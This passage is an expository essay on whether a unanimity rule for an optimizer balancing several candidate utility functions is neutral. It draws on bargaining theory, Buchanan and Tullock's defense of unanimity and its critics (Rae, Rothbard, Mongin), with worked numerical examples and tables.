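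For example, suppose y units are worth 2√y to the buyer and cost the seller y²/2, and the buyer has 1 unit of money and the same bargaining power as the seller. In one round, the buyer spends all the money on about 0.84 units and gains 0.84, while the seller gains 0.65. If the sale is split into many tiny rounds, the same payment buys only 0.74 units and each of them gains 0.72. Hu and Rocheteau prove that a buyer who can set the number of rounds chooses one, while a seller who can set it chooses infinitely many. The seller prefers gradual sales because the buyer's cash runs out later.

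### An exchange rate or a path

A designer who wants gains to be independent of staging has to supply either an exchange rate between the candidate utilities or a particular path of expanding options. Given an exchange rate, a proportional solution reaches the same end point for every division into stages, so nobody can influence it by holding some options back until later. The ordinal solution needs no exchange rate, but it gives a definite answer only for a particular path. Choosing that path can then serve the same purpose as choosing weights, much as a planner's shares do in a neutral planning procedure.

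The ordinal solution also contains weights. Each party gets an equal share of every advance of the frontier only because of the symmetry axiom. O'Neill and colleagues note that without this axiom the parties can have any non-negative shares wi that sum to one, with gains at the rate wi/fi. Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 would move the end point in the first row of the table from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). These shares don't depend on the units of utility, but the designer still has to choose them.

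As with step rules, whether an exchange rate or an agenda is easier to defend depends on what the numbers mean. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a split in bargaining theory between treating utilities as meaningless numbers and treating them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Concrete amounts in the same unit already have an exchange rate. If the numbers have no meaningful scale, an agenda may be easier to defend, provided there is a reason for the order of its options beyond the convenience of whoever drew it up.

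### From bargaining sets to gradient steps

The division into stages matters when the available moves differ between stages, for instance because training adjusts only some parameters at first. Interrupting a gradient method doesn't by itself create stages in Kalai's sense. If each step depends only on the current position, an optimizer that stops halfway and restarts continues along the same path.

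In that case, even the endpoint of a rule that equalizes gains can depend on the stages. Steepest common ascent, which gives u1 and u2 equal gains in the two-point example, goes from (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 0). Now suppose that in a first stage the optimizer can only lower x and y by equal amounts. It stops at (−0.25, 1.25), because going further would lower u2. By then u1 has gained 2.06 and u2 only 0.56. When all moves become available, the optimizer goes straight down and ends at (−0.25, 0).

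This doesn't contradict Kalai's theorem, which assumes free disposal. In the bargaining model, the player with utility u1 could discard the extra 1.5 to keep the gains equal. An optimizer on the diagonal can't do this, because each position there fixes both utilities. A bargaining solution also picks from the whole attainable set, while an optimizer that takes short steps can reach only points connected to its start by a path along which both utilities rise.

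The ordinal solution is difficult to apply to an optimizer, which normally has no agenda. The nearest equivalent is the set of first-order gains available from a step of limited length. In O'Neill and colleagues' model, the frontier of each new set looks straighter as the steps get shorter, which is why different bargaining rules lead to the same path. The optimizer's set of gains keeps its curved shape at every step length, so the rules can still give different steps. If the list contains u1 twice, for example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky step still bisects the angle between g1 and g2, while the Nash step points closer to g1, however short the steps are.

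Like the ordinal solution, the Nash step rule does not depend on the units of the utilities. But its end point does depend on the coordinates chosen for the parameters, which take the place of the agenda.

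## Whether the rule is a neutral safeguard or a value choice

Coordinates, units and agendas affect where the optimizer ends up, though they have little to do with what anybody values. A designer might still call the unanimity rule neutral, because it only determines which moves to allow. Critics can reply that the optimizer always ends up somewhere, so leaving the outcome to arbitrary details doesn't avoid the choice. Political theorists have had much the same argument about unanimous voting.

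### The case for neutrality

Suppose one of the candidate utilities is right and the designer has no idea which. Every accepted move raises all the candidates, including the right one, so the designer can rule out a loss without knowing how likely each candidate is to be right.

Duplicates also don't change which moves the rule allows. If the list contains u1 twice, the second copy rules out the same moves as the first. Duplicates do affect majority voting and averaging. With three candidates on the list, two extra copies of u1 would let it determine the result of every majority vote and would raise its share of an average from a third to three fifths.

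The classic political defense of unanimity is *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. An action has an external cost if it harms other people without compensating them, as pollution does. Buchanan and Tullock argue that majority voting imposes external costs on the minority. One of their examples is an oil field with many owners, who all lose if everybody drills without limit. An owner with more modern equipment may welcome collective limits, but the majority may vote for quotas that suit the others better. Only a veto fully protects that owner. They conclude that a rational person would always want the group to decide unanimously if reaching decisions took no time or effort.

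Bargaining until everybody agrees can take a lot of time and effort, and Buchanan and Tullock regard this as the only good reason to use any rule other than unanimity. People may therefore agree unanimously to let a majority decide some questions, before they know which side of future votes they will be on. (The veto contract between Ana and Ben worked in a similar way.) Each person compares the gains they expect from votes they win with the losses they expect from votes they lose, so nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's.

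The difficulty of negotiating agreement is a weaker reason to relax unanimity for an optimizer, because candidate utilities don't negotiate and a computer can check very quickly whether ten numbers have risen. The remaining drawbacks are that vetoes block some gains and that it can be hard to find moves that raise every utility.

### An option that nobody has to approve

Suppose the optimizer in the two-point example can choose only between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). If it starts at (0, 0), it stays there because moving would lower candidate utility u1. If it starts at (0.5, 0), it stays there because moving would lower u2. The options and utilities are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs.

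Voting theorists call a rule neutral if it treats the alternatives equally. Unanimity is not neutral in this sense, because a new option needs everybody's support, while the current one stays if a single voter prefers it. Unanimity does treat the voters equally, since each has one veto. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg, 2021) cites Kenneth May's theorem that, for choices between two alternatives, simple majority rule is the only method that treats the alternatives equally, treats the voters equally and lets extra support break a tie.

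Economists can avoid this problem by declining to judge. According to Buchanan and Tullock, welfare economists who followed Pareto endorsed Pareto improvements and said nothing about changes that helped some people and harmed others. An optimizer has to end up at one point or the other even when it can't rank them. It stays where it is, so in practice the lack of a ranking has the same effect as ranking the current point higher.

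The political scientist Douglas Rae made a similar criticism of unanimous government. *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) argues that governing by everyone's consent is logically impossible. Inaction is a policy too, so if one person wants a law and another opposes it, one of them has to live under a policy they didn't accept. In Rae's example, a universal veto would let him keep his 27th fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child.

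The bias towards inaction grows with the number of people. If a policy has an independent chance p of harming each of n people, the chance that it harms nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent risk for each of 1,000 people, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. Rae acknowledges that other voting rules share some of the faults he finds in unanimity. For example, majorities can also pass up changes that would benefit everyone.

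In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld a 1914 Virginia law that let the state destroy red cedars within two miles of an orchard without compensating their owners, some of whom had sued. The cedars host cedar rust, a fungus that doesn't harm them but attacks apple trees. The Court reasoned that doing nothing and letting the disease damage the orchards would have been "none the less a choice" (opinion reproduced on FindLaw).

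Buchanan later debated this case in print with the economist Warren Samuels. In *Whose State and Whose Economy?*, Petach concludes from Samuels's side of the debate that unanimity gives a government no guidance when neither action nor inaction would win everyone's consent. Here the cedar owners opposed the law, and the apple growers would have opposed doing nothing.

The case also differs from the two-point example because the orchards in Virginia got worse if nobody acted, whereas nothing in the example changes while the optimizer stays put. If we measure losses from today's position, even inaction fails the test, because the apple growers lose. If we measure them from what would happen without any action, inaction passes automatically and destroying the cedars fails. A designer whose optimizer works in a changing world has to choose one of these baselines. Under the second, a candidate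 utility can fall below its starting value even if the optimizer never accepts a harmful move.

The default doesn't have to be the current state of affairs. Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist, proposed in 1896 that parliaments should decide on taxes and spending almost unanimously. Rae notes that Wicksell's system requires unanimity to sustain spending as well as to increase it. A veto could therefore end an existing program, whereas under the optimizer's rule it can only preserve what is already there.

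The step rule also acts like a set of unstated weights, because it determines the implied weights at the end point. A defender of unanimity can correctly reply that these weights don't prove anybody made a value judgment, since every point of the segment has them, even one picked by coin toss. But a designer who knows what the rules do is still responsible for choosing one. From (0.5, 2), for example, replacing steepest common ascent with the Nash rule benefits u1 at the expense of u2.

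### "We start from here"

Buchanan's critics came from opposite ends of politics. Petach reports that Samuels saw Buchanan's approach as a defense of the existing power structure, whatever it was. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, had reached a similar conclusion in a 1960 letter about the manuscript of *The Calculus of Consent*. The letter was later published as *Buchanan and Tullock's The Calculus of Consent*. Rothbard distinguished between using social contract theory to set an ideal for governments to move towards and using it to approve what they already do. He thought that Buchanan and Tullock mainly did the latter, by assuming that everybody had agreed to the constitution and then treating decisions made under it as unanimous in some sense, even when some people lost.

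Rothbard considered this agreement imaginary. Buchanan and Tullock had suggested that even a thief favors laws against theft, because they protect the thief's own property. Rothbard replied that professional thieves know what they do for a living and would benefit from weaker laws. He also complained that "unanimity" in the manuscript sometimes meant 80 per cent agreement. The Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent* calls this his best objection. An optimizer has the same problem if it ignores the candidate utility that conflicts most with the others, because its guarantee then no longer covers that utility.

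Rothbard's main objection also applies to a claim a designer might make, that every candidate endorsed the final result. When steepest common ascent goes from (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 0), both utilities end higher than they started. But u1 would be even higher at any point further left on the segment, and u2 at any point further right. The unanimity rule shows that the end point is better than the start by every candidate utility, but not that it is better than the other points where the optimizer could have stopped.

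In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan answers the charge that he is defending the status quo. He writes that the status quo is unique simply because it exists, and that any change has to begin from it. "We start from here." He denies that this amounts to approval, and says almost everyone would privately prefer some other arrangement, at least in part.

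Buchanan also explains why people with privileges might agree to give some of them up. Suppose A and B would have 10 and 2 units of goods under anarchy. They agree to disarm, which saves each 5 units and leaves them with 15 and 7. Later, A believes that B has grown stronger and that a return to anarchy would leave each with 6. The old agreement now looks fragile, so A may accept a new division of 13 and 9 to make it more secure. Both consent, even though A gives up 2 units.

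In Buchanan's example, A compromises for fear of ending up with less than the status quo provides. That pressure is absent among candidate utilities in a program, because the unanimity rule prevents any of them from falling below its status quo value. If u2 is high at the start, it stays high for as long as the optimizer doesn't move, because the program has no mechanism for ending the arrangement on u1's behalf.

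Munger and Vanberg separate two complaints about privileging the status quo. The first is that unanimity treats the alternatives unequally, because the status quo needs fewer supporters. The second is that it treats people unequally, because those who like the status quo can impose it on everyone else. They call this a serious challenge, but they think critics confuse the claim that change must begin from the present arrangements with the claim that those arrangements are legitimate. Anyone who denies their legitimacy needs a standard for judging it, and Buchanan doubted that there was one apart from agreement.

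Viktor Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, traces this skepticism to Buchanan's premise that individuals are the only ultimate source of value. On this view, we can't judge a policy directly, only the process that produced it, by asking whether the people who live under the policy would voluntarily agree to that process. Petach gives Samuels's reply that unanimity is only one standard among many and needs a justification like any other.

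Buchanan's argument is strongest when the candidate utilities belong to different people, because a designer who overrides one of them is substituting their own judgment for someone else's. The argument is much weaker when the candidates are guesses about what a single person values, because a wrong guess represents no one who is entitled to a say. The only reason to give a guess a veto is that it might be correct. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the guess is to be correct and how much is at stake, but under the unanimity rule every guess gets a veto regardless of either.

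Even when the candidates do represent different people, an optimizer that works from estimated utilities doesn't obtain the actual consent that Buchanan required. Munger and Vanberg explain that he insisted on it for two reasons. He thought that preferences emerge only in the process of choosing, and that outside experts couldn't know them anyway. An expert's proposal is therefore a hypothesis that everybody will gain, which is tested by whether they all accept it.

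### Paying for agreement

Compensation can persuade people to accept a change they would otherwise veto. Buchanan and Tullock use the example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors. If the harm is greater than the cost of preventing it, the government can tax the neighbors to pay for the factory's new equipment, and everyone gains. They conclude that if no such scheme could win everyone's support even with free bargaining, the supposed external cost isn't real. According to Petach, Buchanan similarly argued that the growers and the cedar owners in the cedar case might have reached their own bargain, and that people have no incentive to organize such bargains if the state can redefine their property rights at any time.

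In the two-point example, compensation lets the optimizer reach (0, 0) from either start, but the start still determines who pays. Suppose that u1 and u2 belong to two people, and that each utility also rises by 1 for every unit of money its owner receives. Moving from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0) raises u1 by 0.625 and lowers u2 by 0.375. If the first person pays the second more than 0.375 but less than 0.625, both gain and the rule allows the move. Moving from (−0.5, 0) to (0, 0) lowers u1 and raises u2, so the second person pays the first.

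Money also provides an exchange rate between the two people's gains, which the unanimity rule did not require. The bargain ends at (0, 0) only because both people value position equally relative to money. If the second person valued it three times as much, the bargain would end at (0.5, 0).

Compensation can be expensive. *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al* explains that people who give up a privilege must receive the present value of all the income they expected from it, along with a credible commitment that the payment will arrive. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that would be $2,000 for a privilege worth $100 a year indefinitely. Critics who think the privilege was unjust will object to paying for it at all. A test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks avoids this expense by requiring only that the winners could compensate the losers. Because no one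 has to pay, the test doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

If the candidates are guesses about one person's values, there is no separate loser to compensate. The designer can offset a loss in u2 only by changing some other part of the outcome to raise u2. If u2 turns out to be the wrong guess, that change is wasted.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that a unanimous preference gives an outside observer no reason to share it if people hold it for different reasons. He calls such a preference spurious. His argument challenges the assumption we have made so far, that agreement is worth something once the optimizer reaches it.

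His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbor. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others value the old way of life and expect it to survive, because their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. They want the bridge for its convenience.

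| Group | Gain if the old way of life ends | Gain if it survives | Their estimate of the chance that it ends | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernizers | 10 | 0 | 90% | 9 |
| Traditionalists | −10 | 1 | 5% | 0.45 |

Both groups expect to gain, so the bridge passes. But if both put the chance at 50 per cent, the traditionalists would expect to lose 4.5 and would veto it. They would support the bridge only if the shared estimate were below 1 in 11. Mongin shows that such cases are common. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for conflicting reasons.

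An optimizer can avoid this kind of spurious agreement by using the same forecast for every candidate utility. This is natural when one program computes them all, but takes more care when the candidates come from models of different people, because those models may include people's beliefs as well as their values.

A shared forecast doesn't help in another version of the example, where everybody already knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and bring the poor more convenience. A group that Mongin calls the cynics want the old way of life to end but would rather not help the poor, who might then demand more political power. The sentimentalists want to help the poor but keep the old way of life.

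| Group | End of the old way of life | More convenience for the poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Mongin argues that an observer has to decide whether each consequence is good or bad, and that the two groups' agreement can't settle this because their reasons conflict.

This seems too strong if the designer is confident that one of the candidates is right. The bridge is then worth 2 whichever one it is, and also under any weighted average of them. But each candidate may be right about a different consequence. Someone who shares the sentimentalists' attachment to the old way of life and the cynics' attitude to the poor would score the bridge at −2. Unanimity protects against choosing the wrong candidate from the list, but not against a true utility that combines parts of several candidates.

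A designer can look for this problem by scoring each consequence separately. If every consequence is a gain under every candidate utility, any combination of their scores will also be a gain. Requiring this of every move would stop the optimizer much earlier, so the test may work better as a warning than as a rule.

Agreement can mislead even when people reason in the same way. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10 per cent of the balls are white, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will say 10 per cent, the chance that the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black will say 90 per cent. If both say 10 per cent, an observer can deduce that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. Candidate utilities that a designer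 estimates from separate data could likewise agree on a conclusion that the combined data would overturn.

### Three kinds of neutrality

"Neutral" could describe whether a given move passes, which end points the optimizer can reach from its start, or where it actually ends. The table shows how changes in the setup affect each one.

| What changes | Whether a move passes | Attainable end points | Actual end point |
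|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Units of a utility | Same | Same | Can change, but not under the Nash rule |
| Coordinates | Same | Same | Can change |
| Order of offers | Same | Same | Can change |
| Division into stages | Same | Same | Can change, unless gains keep a fixed ratio |
| Duplicate of a candidate | Same | Same | Can change, but not under steepest common ascent |
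| New candidate that disagrees | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Once the designer has fixed the starting point and the list of candidates, the permission test and the range of attainable end points are neutral in every respect listed here, but the actual end point is not. Some rules remove one kind of dependence but leave others. The fixed ratio in Kalai's theorem also requires an exchange rate between utilities.

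Even when a planner can reach every attainable optimum by adjusting shares, as in the theorems of Champsaur and Cornet, somebody still has to choose which one to aim for. How much that choice matters depends on the width of the attainable range, which a designer can calculate before running the optimizer and report with the result.

### What a designer can do

A designer can try to justify the starting point, for example by arguing that people have relied on that system safely for years, so a fall below its level would be a real harm. A starting point close to the Pareto set needs a stronger justification than a distant one, because it largely determines where the optimizer stops.

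The designer can also state a criterion for choosing among the attainable end points, such as equal gains or the highest total. Both need a common scale, but unanimity limits the damage if that scale is wrong, because the criterion can select only points where no candidate utility has fallen. From (0.5, 0.5), a criterion that gave all the weight to u1 would choose (0.29, 0), where u2 is the same as at the start. Without unanimity, the same criterion would choose (−1, 0), where u2 is −2. Stating the criterion also gives other people something definite to criticize.

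Choosing at random avoids favoring a candidate, but it can leave every utility lower on average than a compromise would. Tossing a coin to choose between the two ends of the segment gives each utility an average of −1. Drawing a point uniformly from the whole segment gives each an average of about −0.67. The midpoint gives both −0.5 for certain. A lottery makes more sense for separate options with no compromise between them, such as anchovy and pepperoni pizzas. Even then, somebody has to set the odds, if only by deciding which options to include.

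Of these options, only asking people can provide new information about their values. A good time to ask is when the optimizer has found several end points that are at least as good as the start by every candidate utility, because no answer can then push a candidate below its starting value. The answers may also show that some candidates are wrong, and removing those can allow moves they had blocked. When the candidates represent different people, asking them also comes closest to the actual consent that Buchanan required.

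Asking people to rank the end points takes time, especially when many people have to agree, and whoever chooses which end points to present can influence the answer. Rae observes that a self-centered search for alternatives is enough to cause this, even without bad intentions. Some people may also be unable to rank the end points. The designer should then let them say so, use a stated criterion or a lottery instead, and tell them which was used.
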